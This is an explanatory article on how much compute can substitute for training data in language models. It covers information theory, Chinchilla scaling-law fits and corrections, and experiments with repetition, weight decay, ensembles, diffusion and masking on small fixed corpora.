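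The boundary between structure and facts moves as knowledge grows. In 1880 physicists had to measure the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. Now they can calculate them from quantum theory and a few measured constants. A system with vast compute could probably calculate many more of the facts we now have to measure, but it would still need the measured constants.

A system trained on very little text could therefore reason well and still not know most facts. Letting it consult a library would help, but the library is also data. Nobody knows how much of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining goes towards teaching facts and how much towards teaching structure that a better learner could work out for itself.

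### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a theorem that seems to rule out getting more from data by computing on them. Let X be what the learner wants to know about, D the data, and Z anything the learner computes from the data, such as a trained model. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through D, then

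I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

The data-processing inequality implies that a model's rewrite of its training text, however long, contains no more information about the world than the model and the original text together.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to models that train repeatedly on their own output. The information about the task can stay level or fall with each round, and in practice it falls, which is how they explain model collapse, the decline of models trained this way. They give the example of a model that judged other models' answers and then trained on its own judgements. It became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. They conclude that such a loop can improve a model only if a signal S from outside, such as a verifier or a fixed judge, supplies information.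 The upper limit then becomes

I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

where the second term is what S reveals about X beyond what the data already do.

The inequality is correct, and it settles the question for arbitrary facts but not for structure, because mutual information is defined as if everything that follows from the data were already known. In the switch puzzle without noise, the first 100 examples almost certainly determine the rule, so the next 900 or so add practically no mutual information. But those extra examples reduce the work of finding the rule from 8 × 10¹² steps to 10⁹. A learner limited to a few billion steps can't solve the puzzle from the first 100 examples by any known method, but can solve it easily with all of them.

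DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess through self-play, is a larger example. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best moves in every position, so in this sense AlphaZero's skill adds no information to them. But nobody can find the best move just by reading the rules. Li and colleagues would count the game as an outside signal, but that accounts only for the information in the rules. The trained network takes up megabytes, and most of what it contains had to come from computation.

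### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that takes the learner's limited compute into account. Imagine storing a data set as a program that captures its patterns, together with the corrections needed to recover the exact data from the program's predictions. Consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

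|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using the program's probabilities. Epiplexity is the length of the winning program. The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, meaning the part of the data that looks random to a learner with that time limit.

A string that repeats 01 has low entropy and low epiplexity, since a very short program predicts it perfectly. A string of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator, which is a short program that turns a small random seed into a long string that looks random. In ordinary information theory, the long string contains no more information than the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for a learner with limited time, the string has nearly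 the maximum entropy for its length, so computation has increased the information in it for that learner.

That proof concerns randomness, which is useless for learning. The theory is weaker for useful structure. The researchers prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that data with growing epiplexity exist, but the amount they can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the data's size. The definition also limits the winning program's running time but not the time needed to find it. A program with the ten important switches written into it is short and fast, so the definition does not reflect how hard the switch puzzle is to solve.

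The practical estimates do include the compute used in training. The simpler one is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. The loss never falls on random data and falls almost at once on a trivial pattern, so the area is small in both cases. It is large when the model keeps improving for a long time. A more rigorous method trains one model on another's output and adds up the gaps between their predictions. It is 2 to 10 times slower, and the two estimates can differ severalfold, but they usually rank data sets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither provides a signal that takes little compute to calculate and that developers could train a model on directly.

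The clearest experiment uses cellular automata. Finzi and colleagues filled a row of 64 cells with random 0s and 1s, updated every cell 48 times by a fixed rule, and trained a language model to predict the final row from the first. They compared rules that were equally short and took the same amount of compute to run. The model learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, it kept improving, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Computation can evidently turn a short rule and some random bits into rich training material, but the same amount of computation can also produce noise.

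A model can also learn to do things that the program that generated its data did not have to do. When the researchers hid some of the starting cells, generating the data was no harder, but the model had to infer what was missing, and the compute it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The order of the data matters too. The researchers trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After further training, the board-first models were about as good at chess puzzles as the moves-first models and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

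Among natural data, text had the most epiplexity and small images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images appeared random. This fits the observation that pretraining on text transfers to more tasks. But epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, regardless of its use, and a model could learn a lot about cellular automata that doesn't help with law or medicine.

The most relevant result for a learner with little text is an estimate by Finzi and colleagues that the epiplexity, or learnable structure, of a fixed data set levels off as compute grows without limit. Using published formulas for how loss depends on data, they estimate that the limit for D tokens is proportional to D¹⁻ᵝ, where β describes how quickly loss falls with more data. If β were 0.3, a data set 100,000 times smaller would yield about 3,000 times less structure. This extrapolates from current training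 methods, so a learner that made better use of each example might extract more.

### No free lunch

Learning from few examples always depends on a prior that suits the world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses David Wolpert's theorem that, averaged over every possible way of giving inputs one of two labels, every learner is right on exactly half of the examples it hasn't seen. For every labelling that makes a learner's guess right, another fits the same examples and makes the guess wrong. Learning is possible in practice because real problems are not a random selection from these labellings. The paper shows that real data sets compress well, which almost no random ones do, and that neural networks favour simple patterns even before training. Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs is a prior of the same kind. In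 the switch puzzle, 100 examples were enough because the learner was given the fact that exactly ten switches mattered. Given only that the rule was a parity of some of the switches, it would need about 1,000 examples, however much compute it had. Given nothing about the form of the rule, it would still be guessing about every setting it hadn't seen, even after a million examples.

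## How scaling laws price data against compute

Theorists can calculate how much computation replaces a missing example in a puzzle with switches, but for text researchers have to measure it. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses. The formula predicts how much larger a model has to be to make up for less text.

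### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law takes its name from Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind built to test it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, give it as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Their constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

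E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. It combines the effects of a smaller sample of the language and fewer updates to the model's parameters, since training on fewer tokens reduces both.

The researchers fitted the formula to more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. No training text was repeated, so the formula has no term for repetition. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Despite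 this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven points better than Gopher.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit using the results of 245 runs, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published constants did not match these results. Part of the mismatch came from rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of its authors later confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

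The correction changes the formula's optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. With the original constants, Chinchilla's data term is twice its parameter term (0.16 against 0.08), which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the corrected constants, the two terms are about equal and the optimal ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla had.

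### How much data a larger model saves

A model is compute-optimal if no other split between parameters and tokens gives a lower loss for the same compute. Suppose a developer has such a model and wants to reach the same loss with less text by using more parameters. Call the parameter term P and the data term Q. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents, the saving from ten times the parameters works out as follows:

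1. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so 1% more parameters and 1% fewer tokens cost the same. This change lowers P by 0.34% and raises Q by 0.28%. At the best split the two effects cancel, so 0.34P = 0.28Q, which makes P equal to 0.8235Q.
2. Ten times the parameters divides P by 10^0.34, or 2.188. P falls from 0.8235Q to 0.3764Q.
3. The loss has dropped by 0.4471Q, so the data term can rise to 1.4471Q before the loss is back where it started.
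4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28. It reaches 1.4471Q when the number of tokens falls by a factor of 1.4471^(1/0.28), which is 3.7.
5. The developer needs 10/3.7 times the compute, or 2.7 times.

If the number of parameters grows without limit, P disappears and the data term can rise to (1 + b/a) times its old value. The data requirement therefore never falls by more than a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

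which is 8.5 for the original exponents and 7.1 for the corrected ones.

| Parameters | Data saving, original exponents | Compute | Data saving, corrected exponents | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7-fold | 2.7 times | 3.5-fold | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 6.0-fold | 17 times | 5.3-fold | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3-fold | 137 times | 6.3-fold | 160 times |
| Infinite | 8.5-fold | Infinite | 7.1-fold | Infinite |

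The first few doublings of compute save a useful amount of data for a reasonable amount of extra compute. After that, each doubling takes more compute than the last and saves almost no data.

### Patel's argument from the limit

This limit is the main quantitative evidence against the claim that compute is enough. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2026, uses it to answer the common objection that models might learn as efficiently as people if they were about 20 times larger. The objection assumes that a synapse does roughly the work of a parameter. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while frontier models may have around 5 trillion parameters. Patel replies that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data requirement only about tenfold, and that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than models. His tenfold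 figure is a little high, which favors the objection. By the formula, a model 20 times larger would need only four to five times less data.

The corrected formula also suggests that even a gigantic model would learn little from the amount of text a person encounters. With infinitely many parameters and one pass over 200 million tokens, its loss would be about 3.73. A compute-optimal model with 54 million parameters and 1.4 billion tokens would reach the same loss. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 2.4%, compared with about 14% for Chinchilla. These figures are rough because all the models used to fit the formula were trained on more than 200 million tokens.

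The limit in Patel's comparison applies to compute-optimal models, and many of today's models are far from compute-optimal. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text than the formula recommends because it is cheaper to run afterwards. The dense 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a model with 114 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with 2 trillion tokens and a third of the compute. An infinitely large model would need about 290 billion tokens, 1/76 of what K2-Horizon used. Some of the apparent inefficiency of current models therefore comes from developers' choice to reduce running costs. But even if the formula holds that far outside its range, 290 billion tokens is still about 1,400 times what a person takes in.

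The essay also says that different constants would not change the nature of the result. This is true of the fits published so far, but if a and b were both 0.06, the limit would be about 100,000-fold. The argument therefore depends on the measured exponents as well as the shape of the formula.

### Whether the two terms really add

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the parameter and data terms are added together in the formula for loss. They based this on results in optimisation theory where the speed of convergence doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If they were right, doubling the data would lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

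Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two sets of training runs. One was Farseer, a public set of 404 runs with models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, and the other was a set of 134 runs of their own. Extra data helped large models more than small ones. The additive formula was accurate for models with a moderate amount of text for their size, but its errors reached several percent for models with far too much or far too little. The researchers propose a formula with one more constant:

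L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

Setting k to 1 in the new formula gives the Chinchilla formula. Videau and colleagues found values of k between 0.31 and 0.45 on two sets of runs, Meta's own and Farseer. For the largest held-out runs, the new formula reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's set, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on Farseer. On Hoffmann and colleagues' data, k was 0.77 and the two formulas predicted about equally well. Videau and colleagues warn that training settings can change how strongly model size and data appear to interact, which may partly explain these differences.

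Other recent work finds problems with the additive formula. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the formula fits poorly at extreme model sizes and amounts of data, and that the Skaling formula gives better predictions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Chinchilla's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grows. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* shows, in experiments with repeated text, that the penalty for having 100 million unique tokens instead of 400 million grows with model size. A formula that couples model size and data predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with about a fifth of the additive formula's error.

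None of this helps the case for replacing data with parameters. If large models gain more from extra data, they also lose more when data is scarce. The outer power k doesn't affect the derivation of the limit either, since two models with the same sum inside the brackets have the same loss whatever k is. The same calculation therefore works with the new exponents:

| Training runs | Formula | a | b | Largest possible data saving |
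|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Additive | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5-fold |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as corrected | Additive | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold |
| Farseer | Additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14-fold |
| Farseer | Coupled | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Meta's own | Additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1-fold |
| Meta's own | Coupled | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Coupled | 0.8 | 1 | 2.3-fold |

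The last row comes from the older formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which also couples size and data:

L = [(N₀/N)^0.8 + D₀/D]^0.095

Here N₀ and D₀ are constants. The formula has no floor like E, so it predicts that the loss eventually falls to zero, though Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the trend has to flatten out before then. They concluded that larger models are more sample-efficient and that developers should spend most new compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended using 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend using about 3.2 times as much of both. They attribute the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team using one learning-rate schedule for every training length, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

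People sometimes cite Kaplan and colleagues' finding as evidence that sheer size could overcome a shortage of data. Their own formula gives the smallest saving in the table. It also allows for some repetition, because they trained on small data sets until the loss on held-back text stopped improving. (This makes the comparison with the other rows approximate, since the compute they used was not simply proportional to parameters times unique tokens.)

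### What the limit leaves out

Every row of that table is a long extrapolation. Using ten times the parameters and 3.7 times less data lowers the ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to about 0.5. With a hundred times the parameters, it falls to about 0.03. Training such models on fresh text wastes compute, so few researchers do it. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute, and the researchers couldn't explain why. If poor training settings didn't cause the higher losses, very large models save even less data than the formula predicts.

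*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains why it matters to include runs with unusual ratios of tokens to parameters. If every model in a fit has the same ratio, model size and the amount of data always rise together, so the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. A formula that includes an interaction between the two may need runs at three or more ratios.

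A larger gap in Patel's argument is that the Chinchilla formula covers only one way of using more compute, which is to train a bigger model on a single pass through the text. One pass over a small data set gives a model few updates as well as few examples, but a developer with unlimited compute could make repeated passes to get more updates from the same text. The developer could also combine several models or use stronger regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text. The formula has no variable for any of these methods, so only experiments on a fixed body of text can measure how much they help.

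Better training methods could greatly reduce the data requirement. With the corrected exponents, a method that halved the data term at every data size would cut the requirement 6.7-fold, almost as much as an infinite number of parameters would. To cut it 100,000-fold, a method would have to make the data term about 67 times smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future models and training approaches should aim for larger exponents.

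The limit is therefore good evidence for Patel's narrower claim that making current models bigger will not bring them close to human efficiency. The coupled formulas support this claim as strongly as the additive one does. The limit is much weaker evidence about compute in general, because a method that learns more from each example might well need a lot of compute.

### Why loss follows a power law

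In all these formulas, the penalty for limited data falls as a power of the number of tokens. With the corrected exponents, halving the penalty takes about 6.7 times as much data, halving it twice takes 44 times as much, and halving it three times takes almost 300 times as much. This is why developers need so much text for small improvements, and why a learner that did not follow the power law could need far less.

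*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* summarises one explanation, in which language consists of many separate skills or facts and a few of them come up far more often than the rest. Suppose the r-th most common skill comes up in proportion to 1/r^1.5, and a model has to meet a skill a certain number of times to learn it. A skill ranked four times lower is eight times rarer, because 4^1.5 = 8, so a model trained on eight times the text learns four times as many skills. The skills it still lacks account for a share of the text proportional to 1/√r, where r is now the number of skills learned, so that share halves. Since eight times the data halves the remaining loss, b = 1/3, which is close to the measured values.

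This theory assumes that a model learns each skill from examples of that skill. That is reasonable for arbitrary facts, but a learner that could work out rare skills from common ones would improve faster.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, give a different explanation based on redundancy. They study a perceptron, a simple neural network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The first random examples show roughly where the boundary is. After that, most new examples lie well to one side of it, where the perceptron already classifies them correctly, so each one adds less information than the last. The error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

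### Choosing better examples

If most examples are redundant, a developer could discard them, which Sorscher and colleagues call data pruning. In their perceptron version, they briefly train a probe model on the whole data set and score each example by its distance from the model's decision boundary. They then train a new model on only the hardest examples, which are those closest to the boundary. Their theory predicts that the error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each halving of the error would take a fixed number of extra examples, rather than multiplying the data set by a fixed factor, as a power law requires.

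This works only if the developer keeps a smaller fraction of the data as the original collection grows. If the fraction stays the same, the error drops quickly at first and then returns to the ordinary power law. With a small collection, keeping the hardest examples works worse than choosing at random. According to the theory, the developer should keep the easiest ones instead, because a model has to learn the basics before unusual examples can help it.

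Sorscher and colleagues found signs of better-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers trained on three standard data sets. They also compared ten ways of scoring examples on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most worked poorly, and the best ones required a lot of compute and a label for every image, so the team developed a method that needs less compute and no labels.

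*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports that most methods that rank examples by a score do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less, and argues that they cannot beat the power law in that range. This is a serious problem for the original proposal, which depends on discarding an ever larger share of the data. A better way of choosing examples that doesn't rank them by a score could still work.

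Pruning reduces the amount of text a model trains on, but its developers still need a large pool to select from. Even perfect pruning would therefore not help a developer who has only 200 million tokens. Pruning does suggest that 200 million carefully chosen tokens could teach a model much more than 200 million random ones. But a scoring method that relies on a model trained on the larger pool also uses the discarded text.

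## Experiments that hold the text fixed and add compute

The Chinchilla formula leaves out some uses of compute. To measure them, researchers train models only on a small, fixed body of text and keep increasing the compute. The simplest way to use more compute is to train on the same text again.

### Repeating the text

Until 2023, developers usually trained large language models for a single pass over their training text and had little evidence about how much more passes would help. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for hundreds of passes. In one set of experiments, they fixed the text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the number of passes and parameters. In another, they fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was repeated.

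A few repeats cost almost nothing. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion tokens once. After that the returns faded, and the researchers described the decline with a formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as all the passes together. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, so the total value is a geometric series, and the exponential closely approximates its sum. The researchers fitted the constant R* to their results and got 15.4, which means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

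With that constant, four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are worth one pass over 10.6 times as much. However many passes are added, the equivalent never exceeds 16.4 times as much. A developer who repeats 200 million tokens therefore can't do better than one who trains once on 3.3 billion fresh tokens.

The formula wrongly assumes that extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In the experiments, the loss often started to rise, for example in models trained for 44 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra passes or parameters had visibly done harm. They suspected that better regularisation would prevent the damage, but they kept the usual settings. Their ceiling of 16.4 therefore partly reflects how they trained the models.

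### Unlimited compute on 200 million tokens

A team at Stanford changed those settings in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They used 200 million tokens of web text, close to Patel's estimate of the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. They first tried the standard approach of using more parameters and more passes over the data, but too much of either made the models worse. A 300-million-parameter model overfitted after too many passes, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The best loss with this approach was 3.75.

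Training for more passes over the same text and adding parameters fail for the same reason. A model first learns patterns that recur throughout the text, and these help on new text too. Most of the remaining errors come from details that nothing earlier in the text could predict, such as a stranger's surname or a phone number. The model can reduce those errors only by memorising the details. More passes give it more chances to do so, and more parameters give it more room to store them. The memorised details then lead it to make wrong predictions with confidence on new text.

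Weight decay makes memorising harder. At every update, the training program shrinks each parameter by a small percentage, so a parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up. A common pattern provides that push constantly, while a phone number that appears once in the text provides it only once per pass through the data. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the team found that its largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. At those models' peak learning rate, a parameter that gets no push from the data would halve in about 220 updates, compared with about 6,900 at the usual setting.

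With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. It was still falling at 1.4 billion parameters, which is 140 times as many for this amount of text as Chinchilla's ratio recommends. The fitted curve was

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size of the model roughly halves the distance to the asymptote of 3.43. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of it, so making a single model even larger would achieve very little.

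The team then used the compute to train several models instead of one larger model. The models in this ensemble train on the same 200 million tokens, but they start from different random parameters and process the text in different orders. The ensemble predicts the next token by averaging the models' scores for each possible token. Three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As the team added more models, the loss approached 3.34.

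Those models used the settings that work best for a single model. Training each one for more passes with less weight decay lowered the asymptote to 3.27, even though each one overfit more. Finally, the team estimated what would happen if both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

| Method | What grows without limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing (best run) | 3.75 |
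| One model with strong weight decay | Parameters | 3.43 |
| Ensemble, settings tuned for one model | Number of models | 3.34 |
| Ensemble, settings tuned for the ensemble | Number of models | 3.27 |
| Joint recipe | Parameters and number of models | 3.17 |

To convert these gains into an equivalent amount of data, the team ran the standard method on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the results. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That factor depends on two extrapolations, one to infinitely many models and another to infinitely large ones. The standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble the team actually trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

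The advantage was similar at all four data sizes, and the fitted curves suggest that it would persist with more text. Models with lower loss also did better on three multiple-choice tests, which the team ran only after choosing its methods. On average, its best ensemble outperformed the best standard model by about 9% on these tests.

### Why several models beat one

Suppose two models each give the right token a 20% chance. The first gives 70% to one wrong token and 10% to another, and the second does the reverse. The team's method of averaging scores amounts to taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one. The right token then gets 27%, more than either model gave it, because the models agree about the right token but disagree about which wrong token is likely. In general, the loss of such an ensemble equals the average loss of its members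 minus a term that grows with their disagreement, so averaging doesn't help if all the models make the same mistakes.

This explains why somewhat overfitted members make a better ensemble. Each has memorised different accidents of the text, and those errors partly cancel.

To explain why a larger model fails to learn everything that an ensemble of smaller ones learns, the Stanford team points to a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. In many problems, any one of several clues is enough to classify most examples. A photograph of a car, for instance, may show its wheels, its headlights or both. Once a network can classify nearly all its training examples by the wheels, it has little error left to correct, so further training does little to teach it about headlights. Another network that starts from different random values may learn the headlights first. An ensemble of the two can use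 both clues, so it can recognise a new photograph that shows only one.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, but it can be distilled into a single model the size of one member. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained directly. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size, and its loss was lower than the estimated limit for single models trained only on the original text.

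A lone 300-million-parameter model could even teach a fresh copy of itself to do better than it did, as long as the copy also trained on the real text. No new information about the world entered at any point, so the gain came from using the existing text better. (Generated text has many other uses as a substitute for data.)

The same methods worked on a model already trained on a great deal of text. The team continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens from a mathematics collection of 73 billion. They compared the results with those of a model trained on the whole collection using an earlier paper's settings.

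| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Average score on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, earlier settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, repeated passes as well | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, earlier settings | 39.2% |

The team counts this as a 17.5-fold saving. That probably overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get the improved settings. Smaller batches alone added almost four points at 4 billion tokens and might well have helped with the full collection too.

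### Hiding parts of the text

Another way to get more from repeated text is to change it slightly on each pass. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token, so every pass repeats the same prediction tasks. For a diffusion language model, the training program hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden ones from the visible text on both sides. The hidden tokens differ on each pass, so even the hundredth pass contains new prediction tasks.

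In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens. The ordinary models did better at first but soon overfitted. With 100 million tokens, they did best after about 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 passes. The constant R* in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula was about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for ordinary models.

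R* compares repeated tokens with fresh ones for the same kind of model, so this result does not mean that diffusion models get 30 times as much from a text. Diffusion models also get less from a single pass. Earlier studies found that they needed up to 16 times the compute to match ordinary models when the text was always fresh.

The comparison also used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which the Stanford team later found far too weak for ordinary models. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested whether the advantage came from diffusion itself. They trained models with about 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One was an ordinary model that predicted the next token but had random blanks in its input. Two others had normal input and stronger regularisation. One of these used a weight decay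 of 0.5, and the other used dropout, which switches off a random 10% of certain neurons at each update.

| Model | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with random blanks in the input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, with dropout | 51.3% |

The blanks accounted for nearly all of diffusion's advantage, and both regularised ordinary models did better than the diffusion model. But the diffusion model in this table did not get stronger regularisation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested stronger regularisation on both kinds of model, using 100 million tokens. With weak weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The reported loss for a diffusion model is an upper limit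 on its true loss, so the small remaining difference doesn't show which kind is better. The results were also close at the two other model sizes the researchers tried.

Most of the reported advantage of diffusion therefore came from comparing it with poorly regularised models. That leaves the possibility that random blanks still add something once weight decay is strong. The researchers tested this with masked-input regularisation, which trains an ordinary model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens blanked out:

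total loss = loss on the intact text + λ × loss on the blanked text

The constant λ sets how much the second part counts. The model predicts the next token in both cases. Training takes more compute, but the model runs normally afterward. The blanks make memorising less reliable because the words that would trigger a memorised continuation are often missing.

Masking lowered the loss at every model size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and in all five repetitions of the experiment. The reduction was small, growing from 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. On text that was mostly computer code, with no further tuning, the loss fell by between 0.008 and 0.020. With masking, the largest model also did better on six of eight test scores, gaining ten points on one set of yes-or-no questions.

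The researchers used SoftQ, their formula that couples model size and data, to estimate how much extra unique text would produce the same gains. For a developer with 200 to 400 million tokens, SoftQ estimates that masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The formula also fitted the Stanford team's results better than the older formulas did.

### A contest without a compute limit

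The research group Q Labs runs a public contest called NanoGPT Slowrun, in which participants get 100 million tokens of web text and can use as much compute and time as they like. The entry with the lowest loss on held-out text wins. BabyLM, an older contest, also limits the amount of text but focuses more on how children learn language.

The highest factor with a published paper and public code is 12.9, from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. Three of the four researchers work at Q Labs. Their method resembles an ensemble, and they compare it to Solomonoff induction, which also averages the predictions of many hypotheses that fit the data. Training every model from scratch would waste compute, so they get many models from each training run:

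1. They train a model with 1.8 billion parameters and save a copy every two passes. After each copy, they raise the learning rate sharply, which moves the model away from its current solution, and then lower it again so that it settles on a different one.
2. After the first few cycles, each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predictions. The text shows only which token came next, but the predictions also show which other tokens were plausible.
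3. They fit a weight for each copy on a small additional piece of held-back text, then average the predictions using those weights. Some copies that do poorly on their own get a large weight because they are right where the others are wrong.

In the largest experiment, five such runs made 960 passes in total, produced 480 copies and reached a loss of 2.987. An ordinary ensemble of eight models with 32 passes each, or 256 in total, reached 3.048. The new method matched the ensemble's loss after about 56 passes.

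Ensembling several models helps only after a single model has had enough training. With four training passes in total, one model trained for all four had a loss of 3.365, while an ensemble of four models trained for one pass each had a loss of 3.687.

The contest converts a loss into a data factor using a table of results from small standard models trained on up to 2 billion tokens. By that table, a loss of 2.987 corresponds to 1.29 billion tokens, or 12.9 times the 100 million available. But the standard models are a weak baseline. Ordinary training of the 1.8-billion-parameter model for one pass gives a loss of 3.802, which already counts as a factor of 2.3, and four ordinary passes count as a factor of 4. Everything Mandal and colleagues added after that contributed a further factor of about 3.

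Increasing the number of passes from 256 to 960 raised the saving from 12-fold to 12.9-fold, but lowered the loss by only 0.016. The paper also reports a 16-fold saving based on average accuracy in three tests. This figure is less certain because the results that separate 14-fold from 16-fold differ by less than the margin of error.

### Why the savings do not multiply

| Method | Reported saving | Compared with |
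|---|---|---|
| Repetition (Muennighoff and colleagues) | At most 16.4-fold | One pass |
| Joint recipe (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | 5.17-fold, or 3.75-fold without extrapolation | Repeated passes with weak weight decay |
| Continued training on mathematics (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | 17.5-fold | 73 billion tokens with earlier settings |
| Masked inputs (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*) | 1.3-fold | Repeated passes with strong weight decay |
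| Slowrun (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9-fold | Small standard models |

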